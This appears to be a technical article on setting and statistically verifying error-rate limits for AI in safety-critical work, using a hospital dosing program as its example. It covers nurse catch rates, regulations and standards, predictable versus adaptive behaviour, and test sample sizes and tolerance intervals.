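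The confidence level is how often the test procedure would give a true bound on the error rate. Without a set confidence level, a supplier could test 1,000 doses, find none out of limit and claim success. But a program that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, ten times the permitted rate, would pass that test about 37% of the time. The permitted rate and the confidence level together determine how many cases a fair test needs.

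### Separate limits for groups and directions

Suppose the program makes 100 out-of-limit recommendations in a million, exactly the permitted rate. Only 20,000 of the million are for patients with poor kidney function, but those include 80 of the errors. These patients face an error rate of one in 250, forty times the limit, while everyone else faces one in 49,000. This doesn't show in the overall rate because so few of the doses are for the patients at risk.

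Larwood and colleagues recommend routinely breaking accuracy down by sub-population and comparing the development data with data from the place of use. Every extra group needs its own test cases, so a hospital can't set a limit for every combination of age, illness and drug. It should choose groups for a medical reason, or because the training data included few patients from them, and name the groups before the test.

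The limit should also depend on the direction of the error. Too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, while too little usually leaves the patient in pain until someone corrects the dose. A hospital might therefore keep the limit at one in 10,000 for opioid overdoses and allow one in 1,000 for underdoses. With an antibiotic for a severe infection, too little may be more dangerous than too much.

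### Deriving the rate from a hazard

The permitted rate should come from the harm that the hospital is willing to accept. If it comes from whatever the program happens to achieve, the limit only describes the product. Suppose the hospital accepts one harmful dose per 100,000 recommendations and treats every out-of-limit dose that reaches a patient as harmful. Let $H$ be that acceptable rate, $c$ the share of out-of-limit doses that the nurse catches, and $r_{\text{AI}}$ the rate at which the AI may exceed the limit. Then

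$$r_{\text{AI}} \times (1 - c) \le H \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{AI}} \le \frac{H}{1-c}$$

| Share of out-of-limit doses that the nurse catches | The AI may exceed the limit once in |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 |
| 12% | 88,000 |
| 0% | 100,000 |

All these figures are illustrative, although 12% is the share of errors that the person caught in two of the X-ray experiments described earlier. The figures at the top of the table deserve the most suspicion. A supplier who claims that nurses catch 99% of errors instead of 90% is allowed ten times as many errors, and a small study can easily be off by nine percentage points.

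The formula also needs the right catch rate, the share of the AI's own errors that the nurse catches. Suppose the hospital measures it by planting wrong doses in a training exercise. Nine in ten of the planted errors are obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the nurse catches 95% of them. She can spot the rest only by looking up the kidney test, and she catches 45% of those, so her overall catch rate is 90%.

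The AI rarely misplaces a decimal point, however, and 80% of its errors involve the kidneys. The nurse therefore catches only 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55% of them. If the AI exceeds the limit once in 10,000 doses, patients receive 4.5 harmful doses per 100,000, when the accepted rate is one. To keep to that rate, the AI could exceed the limit only about once in 45,000 doses. In the worst case, the nurse misses every dose that the AI gets wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated weight in the patient's record. The AI alone then has to meet the accepted rate of one in 100,000.

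The catch rate can also change after the AI arrives. In a meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people were more likely to check automation's recommendations against other information when it performed worse. If people check a better system less, part of the improvement is lost. Going by the table, an AI that improved from one error in 10,000 to one in 50,000 would leave patients no safer if the nurse's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%.

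Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people and their computers should be assessed together, as one system, for reliability and safety. For the hospital, this means measuring the nurse's catch rate with the actual program and the errors it makes, then again once the program has become routine.

Aviation engineers reason similarly. Pai works through an aircraft braking system in which a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis. The system can warn the pilots if they approach a restricted area. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment treats the system as an extra layer of protection and classes the loss of a warning as minor. A minor failure may occur once per 1,000 flight hours. In the fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, missed signs account for 4 in 10,000 flights of that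 allowance. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

The network can be less reliable than that on each picture, because it has 12 pictures in which to find a sign, and later software confirms the sign once the network has detected it in enough of them. If six detections were enough, and the network missed the sign in 12% of pictures independently, the system would miss about 1.6 signs in 10,000 and meet the target. But 12 pictures of one sign in the same fog are much alike, so a network that misses the sign once is likely to miss it again. The same problem arises when a nurse misses what the AI misses. A per-picture limit that is set as if misses were independent will allow far too many of them.

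### The 70% figure

A buyer may also ask how reliable an aid must be to help at all. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put this threshold at about 70% for diagnostic automation, meaning alarms and other aids that indicate whether something is wrong. Below it, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

*Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the 70% figure. By the report's count, they used 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect aid. The people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, where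 the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the earlier set. They used the size of each effect instead of scoring its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. People did worse with the aid in only two of the 12 studies. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

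The later analysis supports the general finding that more reliable aids help more, but gives little support for a 70% threshold. That threshold may also be too low for experts. Most participants were not experts in the task, and Rein and colleagues suspect that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable could disrupt air traffic controllers, who already perform well without one.

Their report also shows how much a reliability figure depends on what people count. They examined Conflict Probe, a program that warns controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. On recorded traffic from Washington, with the spacing altered to create conflicts, the best result was 96.4% reliability. That figure included, as correct results, every pair of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other without a conflict or an alert. When the researchers left out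 these pairs, the best result was 19.2%, far below 70%, and at best only about one alert in five was true.

A dose program could look better in the same way if its test contained thousands of routine doses that nobody would get wrong. Even a sound 70% figure would only show where an aid starts to help people, but in the dose example, where a nurse catches 90% of the errors, the AI has to stay inside its limit 99.99% of the time.

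### What the rules require and leave open

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The supplier must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure and no method for finding one, so the supplier has to derive and defend the limit.

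The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out changes to the AI Act and to the EU's main aviation regulation. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would normally include a dose program sold as a medical device.

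Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the ten subjects on which the Commission has requested them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One of these, on quality management, has been published, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The accuracy standard is still a draft, so a supplier who has to set a limit in late 2026 can't yet take it from a finished European standard. The draft is also numbered differently in different catalogues. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German listing, combines accuracy with robustness in Part 2 and dates the draft January 2027, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* makes accuracy a separate Part 4.

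In aviation, EASA is writing its own rules in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to the separate fields of aviation. EASA published new draft technical guidance in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the agency still described both texts as proposals.

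That conference paper calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, with a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. The effort should be in proportion to the risk. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A nurse checking an AI's doses would meet that standard by working out each dose herself, but not by just judging whether the AI's figure is plausible.

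The method for deriving an error rate from the safety assessment is less settled. Pai (2025) found that the available guidance did not explain how to derive a model's performance requirement from a safety objective. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends taking particular care to show how hazard analysis, performance requirements and data requirements together demonstrate the intended behaviour.

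IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does give numbers. It assigns each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, one of four safety integrity levels. These are the bands in its 2010 edition:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failure when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
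| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A hospital uses the dose program all day, so the right-hand column applies. At 50 recommendations an hour, the program's limit of one error in 10,000 comes to 0.005 errors an hour, which is 500 times the upper edge of level 1. Even if the nurse catches 90% of the errors, the rate is still 50 times that edge. The supplier therefore can't describe the limit as equivalent to level 3, although one in 10,000 would be at the border between levels 3 and 4 in the middle column. The hospital's limit may still be reasonable, because one wrong dose and an explosion at a chemical plant are different harms.

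The bands in IEC 61508 set a target failure rate for the safety function as a whole. For the software within that function, the standard prescribes development methods instead of a failure rate, which leaves another gap for AI. Pai describes the same division in aviation, where engineers check numerical targets only for hardware. Pai expects regulators to require such targets for machine-learning components too. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists a newer international document on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC 5469:2024, but it is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no binding failure rates for a model.

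## Choosing between predictable and adaptive behaviour

A hospital that has set a tolerance limit for its dose program still has to decide how much the program's behaviour may vary within that limit. One program might use a single rule to calculate every dose from the patient's weight and latest kidney test. Another might also use the patient's response to the drug the day before, the other drugs on the chart and the habits of the nurse on duty. The second program may give better doses, but the nurse will find its recommendations harder to predict.

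The improvement in doses is an example of adaptive performance, which a system gains by changing its behaviour to suit new conditions, data or partners. Even a model that doesn't change after release can treat two nurses differently, because its inputs include what each of them did before. Designers therefore face the choice between predictable and adaptive behaviour even within a single version.

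### Restricting inputs and actions

The most direct way to make a program predictable is to limit the information it uses. If a dosing program uses only the patient's weight and one kidney test, the nurse can see everything that affects its recommendation. But the program will be less accurate for patients whose correct dose depends on something else, such as a second drug.

A designer can also limit the program's actions. Suppose correct doses range from 100 to 300 mg and the program may recommend only six standard doses. If the designer spaces them well, six are enough to keep every patient within 10% of the correct dose. A nurse who sees any other figure knows something is wrong. But for some patients the rounding alone uses up the whole 10%, which leaves no room for any other error. With eleven standard doses, rounding uses at most 5%, but nurses have more figures to remember. A short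 list also doesn't help nurses tell whether the program has picked the right dose.

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the limit on inputs for systems that act over time. Here, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) caps the average number of bits of information that a policy may take from its observations during one run. Staying in lane, for example, requires only a few of the millions of bits that a car's camera delivers.

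The policy can stay under the cap by predicting its next observation and using bits only on what the prediction missed, or by steering towards situations that are easy to predict. In simulated driving, policies under a tight cap overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front, because overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are.

The cap $C$ also limits how much the policy depends on observations. If the best possible total reward is $R_{\max}$, a version that acts on predictions alone loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ on average. With a cap of 0.02 bits, that is 10% of the best possible reward, and someone could write down most of what the policy will do before it starts. Once the cap reaches 2 bits, the maximum loss in the formula is at least the entire reward, so the formula guarantees nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues say the method's main limitation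 is lower reward on the training task, which they think is probably unavoidable.

### Penalising behaviour that is hard to predict

Instead of a cap, a designer can set a price for unpredictability and let training find the best compromise. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train a policy $\pi$ to achieve

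$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t}^{\pi}\right] - k\,\bar{h}^{\pi}$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning goal. $R_t^{\pi}$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\bar{h}^{\pi}$ is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who knows its earlier states. The weight $k$ sets how much reward the policy may give up to lower the entropy rate by one unit.

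Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly chooses between two corridors. If it always takes the emptier one, and nobody can tell beforehand which that will be, its entropy rate is one bit per choice and it earns a total reward of 10. If it always takes the left corridor, its entropy rate is zero and it earns 9. The objective is then 10 − $k$ for the first policy and 9 for the second, so training favours the fixed route when $k$ is greater than 1.

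The researchers tried several weights on a simulated highway, where a car earned reward for driving fast and lost it for collisions:

| Weight $k$ | Average speed | Entropy rate | Steps per run | Reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (standard method) | 5.62 | −0.88 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.11 | −1.43 | 28.6 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | −1.51 | 29.6 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 5.05 | −1.51 | 29.6 | 20.9 |

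A lower entropy rate means more predictable driving, and the rate can be negative because position and speed are continuous. With the penalty, the cars slowed and stopped overtaking. Their total reward per run rose because the runs lasted longer, but at the highest weight their reward per step was about 9% lower. The smallest weight produced nearly all of the change, so a designer can't assume that doubling the weight $k$ will double its effect.

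At a roundabout, the same penalty made the cars drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and a car that left it sooner spent less time in unpredictable surroundings. A hospital robot might likewise learn to rush through a crowded ward. A designer who penalises unpredictability therefore needs separate limits on speed and distance from people.

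The entropy rate also measures how predictable a system is to a statistical model that knows the system's state. A nurse who glances up as the robot comes round a corner has much less information than that model. The driving experiments had no human observers.

### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

When a robot works next to people, moving predictably can conflict with making its intentions clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and as legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early from the movement.

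Suppose a robotic arm reaches for one of two vials that stand side by side. A nurse who asked for the left vial expects the arm to move straight towards it. A second nurse, who doesn't know which vial the arm will take, can't tell from the straight path until the last moment. If the arm swings wide to the left, she can tell sooner, but the movement will look strange to the first nurse.

A penalty on the entropy rate does not make the goal clear early, because an arm that always takes the same straight path to each vial already scores well. So before choosing a penalty, the designer should find out whether the people nearby will know the goal. If they won't, the arm could take the wider path, or a light could show which vial comes next.

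### Training for the team's payoff

A third way to make an AI more predictable applies to systems that advise people. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, train a model to maximise the payoff of the person and the AI together instead of the AI's own accuracy. They assume that the person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the case costs an extra $\lambda$ in effort. If the person working alone is right in a share $a$ of cases, accepting the AI's answer is worthwhile when its stated confidence is at least

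$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main experiments, the person is always right when solving a task alone. Solving carries a penalty of 0.5 and a wrong decision a penalty of 1, so the person should rely on the AI only when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that threshold the person ignores the AI's answer, so its accuracy makes no difference to the team. The new training can therefore sacrifice accuracy on those cases to produce more answers that are both confident and correct, which gives the person a clearer signal of when to rely on the AI.

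This training gave the team a higher expected payoff than standard training in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two types of model on six datasets. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the expected payoff per case rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

But the expected payoff depends on the model's stated probabilities. If the model's confidence in a correct answer rises from 80% to 99%, the expected payoff rises, even if the person would have accepted the answer either way. When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions instead, the payoff fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. For the hospital model, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

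Expected payoff can be misleading, as a model that assessed credit risk shows. After the new training, its predictions were uncertain in every case, and its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. The simulated person then solved every case alone and earned 0.5 per case, slightly more than the expected payoff of 0.487 with the standard model. But the payoff from actual decisions with the standard model was 0.575, so the person lost a useful aid because of the new training.

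The gains also shrank on most datasets as the penalty for errors rose. For the hospital model, the gain in expected payoff was 0.066 when the penalty for a wrong decision was 1, and zero when it was 5. At a penalty of 5, the person accepts only answers with a stated confidence of about 92% or more, so the AI can help in few cases. Errors in high-reliability work carry high penalties, so this method currently offers it little. Bansal and colleagues also tested the method only on a simulated person, who always trusts the stated confidence and chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

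### Systems that adapt to their users

Experiments with users give mixed evidence on the value of predictability. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) studied toolbars that copied the commands a user would probably need next into a special area. Users were more satisfied when they could predict what would appear there, and also when the software's guesses were more often right. But accuracy had a stronger effect than predictability on how well users performed and how much they used the area.

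That result favours adaptation, but the original commands stayed in their usual places, so a bad guess wasted little more than a glance. A wrong dose is far more harmful, and the nurse may have no equally quick alternative.

People also find a system more predictable when they can see how its designers or users have set it. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner that could be set to favour or avoid certain jobs, such as putting onions in a pot. In some rounds players chose the partner's settings, in others they could see the settings but not change them, and in the rest they couldn't see them.

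Players rated the partner 1.76 points more predictable on a 21-point scale when its fixed settings were visible than when they were hidden, after the researchers adjusted for the score and other factors. Letting players choose the settings did not significantly change predictability further, but it did make them find the partner more effective and enjoyable. A hospital could apply this cheaply by having an adaptive dose program display its current mode.

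On three of the five kitchen layouts, players tended to set the partner to favour one job and avoid the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value predictability above the score. Players could also have wanted a clear division of labour. The ratings measured how predictable the partner seemed, but nobody tested whether players could foresee its next move.

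Adaptation can also mean switching between models. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, start from the idea that people trust an AI less when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about. They train one model to agree with people on those cases and another to be accurate where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested it on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, using data on how people had labelled such pictures to simulate the final decisions.

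| System | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained for its own accuracy | 69.87% | 69.13% |
| One model trained for the team | 64.99% | 70.90% |
| Two models with switching | 82.64% | 75.13% |

Teams did best with the switching system, but that system was also much more accurate than the single models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the person. Amin and colleagues had stopped training each single model once it was about as accurate as a person, so that the person could still contribute. Letting the switching system decide alone would have given even better results than the team achieved.

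In their mathematical analysis, the guaranteed gain from switching is larger when people are usually right about the cases they feel sure of, and when the two kinds of case call for very different models. It is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cases on which people feel sure, so it is about four fifths smaller when that share is 95% than when it is 50%.

The model that agrees with confident people is worrying in a hospital, because a nurse who is confidently wrong is the person who most needs a warning, and this system is built to agree with her. The analysis treats that agreement as harmless because it assumes that people ignore the AI when they feel sure. The nurse would also have to learn two error boundaries and guess which model was answering.

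In joint work, adapting can mean settling on a shared plan. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the cooking game in which partners had to settle on one of three recipes without communicating. It first trained simulated partners to adapt to fixed behaviour, then stopped training them and trained the AI to play with them. The AI thus learned how its actions would influence a partner who was adapting to it.

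With 25 human players, this AI and its partner delivered the dish in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 52.0% for the strongest rival method. The rival also adapted, but it had trained with partners that did not adapt to it. One kind of adaptation therefore beat another, but the result does not show whether either would beat a partner with simple, fixed habits. Players rated how adaptive the AI was, but not how predictable it was.

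The AI may have succeeded partly because it chose a recipe early, which, like legible motion, lets the partner work out the goal. With simulated partners who could all make every recipe, it usually chose early, and the partner followed in 84% of the attempts in which the AI led.

Adapting to one partner can also make a system much less effective with others. Biswas and colleagues found that pairs of AI agents that had learned together succeeded in every attempt with each other, but in only 18.75% of attempts with unfamiliar partners. They had developed private signals that had nothing to do with the task. A hospital that tests an adaptive system with one nursing team should therefore test it with the next shift as well. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) warns that AI teammates that steer coordination may also shape human behaviour in unintended ways.

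### Improvisation in high-reliability organisations

The best argument for adaptation comes from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few errors. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied what these organisations had in common. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich uses a 1999 summary of this research by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld to draw lessons for AI.

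High-reliability organisations assume that their systems can fail in ways nobody has yet seen. They study near misses, look for several explanations of any odd event, and keep a small group constantly aware of how the system is running. Anyone can halt operations. Teams practise handling surprises by combining familiar actions in new ways. Their reliability therefore depends partly on improvising, and a program with one fixed rule cannot improvise when it meets a problem its designers did not foresee.

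Dietterich recommends AI that helps people to improvise. A system could plan a few steps ahead, take the first step and then plan again with new information, instead of following a fixed policy. But he also wants people on the team to be able to predict the system's behaviour, and he doesn't explain how a designer should reconcile this with improvisation.

One answer is to let the system vary its actions as long as the outcome stays within limits. An automated drug pump might change the timing and size of its adjustments for each patient, provided that blood pressure stays within a range the doctor sets and the drug never flows faster than a fixed maximum. The nurse can then predict that no adjustment will break those limits, even though she can't predict each one.

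This answer works only if the system can detect, before acting, that an action would break a limit. It can do this for a cap on the flow of a drug, but not for a limit on deaths over the following month. The answer also doesn't solve the earlier problem of a pump and a nurse adjusting the same drug at once, because the nurse still can't foresee the pump's next move.

High-reliability teams suggest a remedy for that second problem: they improvise using actions their colleagues already know. Similarly, a pump could be free to act at any time but limited to three adjustments that every nurse has practised with, and it could announce each one before making it. It would adapt less well than an unrestricted pump, but the nurse would have far fewer possible actions to anticipate.

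### When to favour each

Adaptation helps most when conditions change quickly. In intensive care, a patient's kidneys can fail within hours, so a dose based on yesterday's test may be dangerous by the afternoon. On a rehabilitation ward, where patients change slowly, an adaptive program may perform very little better than a simple rule, and nurses would still have to learn its more complicated behaviour.

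The choice also depends on how well people can check the output. As described earlier, a fall in the nurse's catch rate can cancel out an improvement in the AI, and she may catch fewer errors if the recommendations vary too much for her to know roughly what dose to expect. Suppose an adaptive program exceeds its limit once in 15,000 doses and a fixed one once in 10,000, but the nurse catches only 80% of the adaptive program's errors, compared with 90% of the fixed one's. Harmful doses would then reach patients a third more often with the adaptive program. If she can check both programs' doses equally well, this objection to the adaptive program doesn't apply.

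Having time to check a system's output matters as much as being able to check it. In 15 police deployments in South Wales, face recognition identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, according to AIhub. Dietterich thinks that an organisation could manage so many false alarms if people carefully checked each one, but that an officer facing someone who may be armed could not make such checks. A system whose behaviour varies in ways that people must interpret is also poorly suited to that situation.

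Predictable behaviour matters more when a surprise could cause serious harm. A nurse can consider an unexpected suggestion on a screen before acting on it, but an unexpected movement by a surgical robot may injure the patient before anyone can react. A designer could let the robot's software adapt the plan it shows the surgeon beforehand but restrict the robot's movements to a path the surgeon has approved.

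A safe fallback makes more adaptation acceptable. If a nurse can reject an odd recommendation and use the pharmacy's standard dose without delay, the hospital can let the dosing program experiment with a wider range of inputs. Switching off a ventilator, however, may kill the patient. Its designers should therefore allow only variations that they have tested and that staff have learned to expect, unless a simpler controller can take over in time.

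## Testing whether the limit is met

A hospital can't test a program on future patients, so it has to judge the program from a sample. The imaginary weight program had to come within 10% of the true weight for at least 95% of patients. Suppose nurses weigh 59 patients and find every estimate within 10%. The hospital can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the program meets the limit. If the program were off by more than 10% for over 5% of patients, the chance of picking 59 patients with no such error would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

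A program that breaks the limit will therefore pass at most one time in 20. The chance that a passing program meets the limit also depends on which programs the hospital tests. If it tested only programs that break the limit, every pass would be a mistake.

The test cases must be a random sample from the operating domain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that the test has to reproduce the mix of cases in real use, which simply using the system "randomly" does not do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody knew how to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

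Random sampling is different from testing where errors seem likely. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a draft technical specification, takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong and choose their techniques accordingly. Such tests are good at finding errors, but they can misstate how often errors occur. If testers pick mostly patients under thick blankets, the failure rate they measure will not match the rate across the whole ward.

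The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, so that an error on one doesn't make an error on the next more likely. The reference values must be right, and the system must stay the same. If the developers retrain the program after a failure, they have a new program and must start the count again from zero.

### Counting failures

For a limit $p$ on the share of errors, a system exactly at the limit gets through $n$ independent cases without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants this to be no larger than $\alpha$, the accepted chance of a false pass, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Taking logarithms, which are negative here and so reverse the inequality, gives

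$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing that a limit of one error in 1,000 is met takes 2,995 cases without failure, and the dose program's limit of one in 10,000 takes 29,956. Because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, dividing 3 by the limit gives a good estimate of the number of cases needed.

If the test does contain failures, the tester needs the exact binomial bound. With $k$ failures in $n$ cases, the upper bound $p_U$ on the error rate solves

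$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate is $p_U$. The system passes if $p_U$ is no higher than the limit. The dose program would have failed this test even if it had been fair to exclude the dialysis patients. Without them, it seemed to pass with four errors in 58,000 doses, but the upper bound is about one in 6,300, which is above the limit.

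Each failure that the plan allows makes the test longer, but also gives a good system a better chance of passing:

| Failures allowed | Cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Cases for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a system with half the permitted error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 | 39% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | about 169,600 | 77% |

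A supplier who plans a test that allows no failures needs a system far better than the limit. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted error rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

For a limit of one in 1,000, the first failure in a test raises the number of cases needed by only 58%. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a statistical test must contain no failures because the number needed is otherwise "astronomical", but this claim is too strong for such a limit. Their warning makes more sense if the developers repair the fault, because they then have to test the repaired system from the start.

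### Bounding the size of errors

Counting failures ignores the size of each error. With a 10% limit, an estimate that is 1% off and one that is 9.9% off both count as successes. A tolerance interval uses the sizes of the errors to give a range that contains, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all errors.

Wilks published the standard method in 1941, and it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The tester takes the absolute size of each error and uses the largest as the bound. This bound is too low only if every sampled error falls below the true 95th percentile, the value that 95% of all errors stay under. For $n$ independent errors, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, give the general condition for covering a share $\gamma$ with confidence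 $\beta$:

$$1 - \gamma^{n} \ge \beta$$

With both at 95%, the smallest $n$ is 59, as in the weight test, because the arithmetic is the same. If the largest of the 59 errors is 8%, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of errors are no larger than 8%. It also learns the margin below the 10% limit, which a count of failures wouldn't show.

Nuclear engineers use the method because each run of an accident simulation can take a lot of computation. Jyrkama and Pandey illustrate it with 59 simulation trials in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* (2019) attributes the method's popularity in the industry to its simplicity and fit with existing regulation.

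The method's weakness is that the bound depends on one extreme case, so a second sample of 59 can give a very different bound. Lee, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, checked this with 3,500 simulated cases. The method gave a valid bound about as often as it should, but the bound varied from sample to sample by as much as the whole uncertainty in the result. Lee recommends using a lower-ranked value from a larger sample as the bound. The second-largest of 93 errors and the fourth-largest of 153 both give the same 95% guarantee.

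These bounds also tend to be cautious. On average, the largest of 59 errors covers 98.3% of all errors, and the fourth-largest of 153 covers 97.4%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) explains that part of this caution arises because the tester can only choose whole positions in the ranking, which often makes the confidence achieved higher than requested, especially in small samples.

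People often confuse a tolerance interval with a confidence interval for the mean error. Suppose estimates for 59 patients are off by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 3.2% to 4.8%. With a hundred times as many patients, it narrows to between 3.9% and 4.1%, but the individual errors are no smaller. A supplier who reports "4% ± 0.1%" has therefore given a precise average without showing whether individual errors stay within the limit.

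A prediction interval concerns only the next value. Luko and Brown compare it with a tolerance interval for a sample of 22 measurements. Without assuming a particular distribution, they give 91% confidence for the prediction interval but only 66% for the tolerance interval. Reaching 95% would take 39 measurements for the prediction interval and 46 for the tolerance interval.

Testers can use fewer cases if they assume that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Blatman and colleagues warn against this for small samples, because the assumption matters most in the tail, where there is least data to check it. Their formulas assume that the mean and standard deviation are known. If the distribution is normal, 95% of values fall below the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations. Guaranteeing 95% takes 2.91 standard deviations if the distribution is known only to have a single peak, and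 4.36 if nothing is known about its shape. The errors of an AI that is nearly always close but occasionally wildly wrong don't follow a normal distribution, so the 1.64 figure could badly understate them.

### Failure rates too low to test

Halving the limit doubles the number of cases needed. To show that no more than one dose in a million is off by more than 50%, a supplier would need about 3 million doses without such an error. A hospital that makes 50 dose recommendations an hour would take nearly seven years to produce that many, and pharmacists would have to work out the correct dose for each one.

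Airliners have to meet far lower limits, at about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test at this level would take. A system that just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights runs for ten billion hours on average before it first fails. Testing ten copies side by side would take 114,155 years, and testing ten thousand would still take 114 years. One failure is also not enough to judge by. In one of their examples, a test that stops at the first failure would more than half the time accept a system ten times worse than required.

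Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

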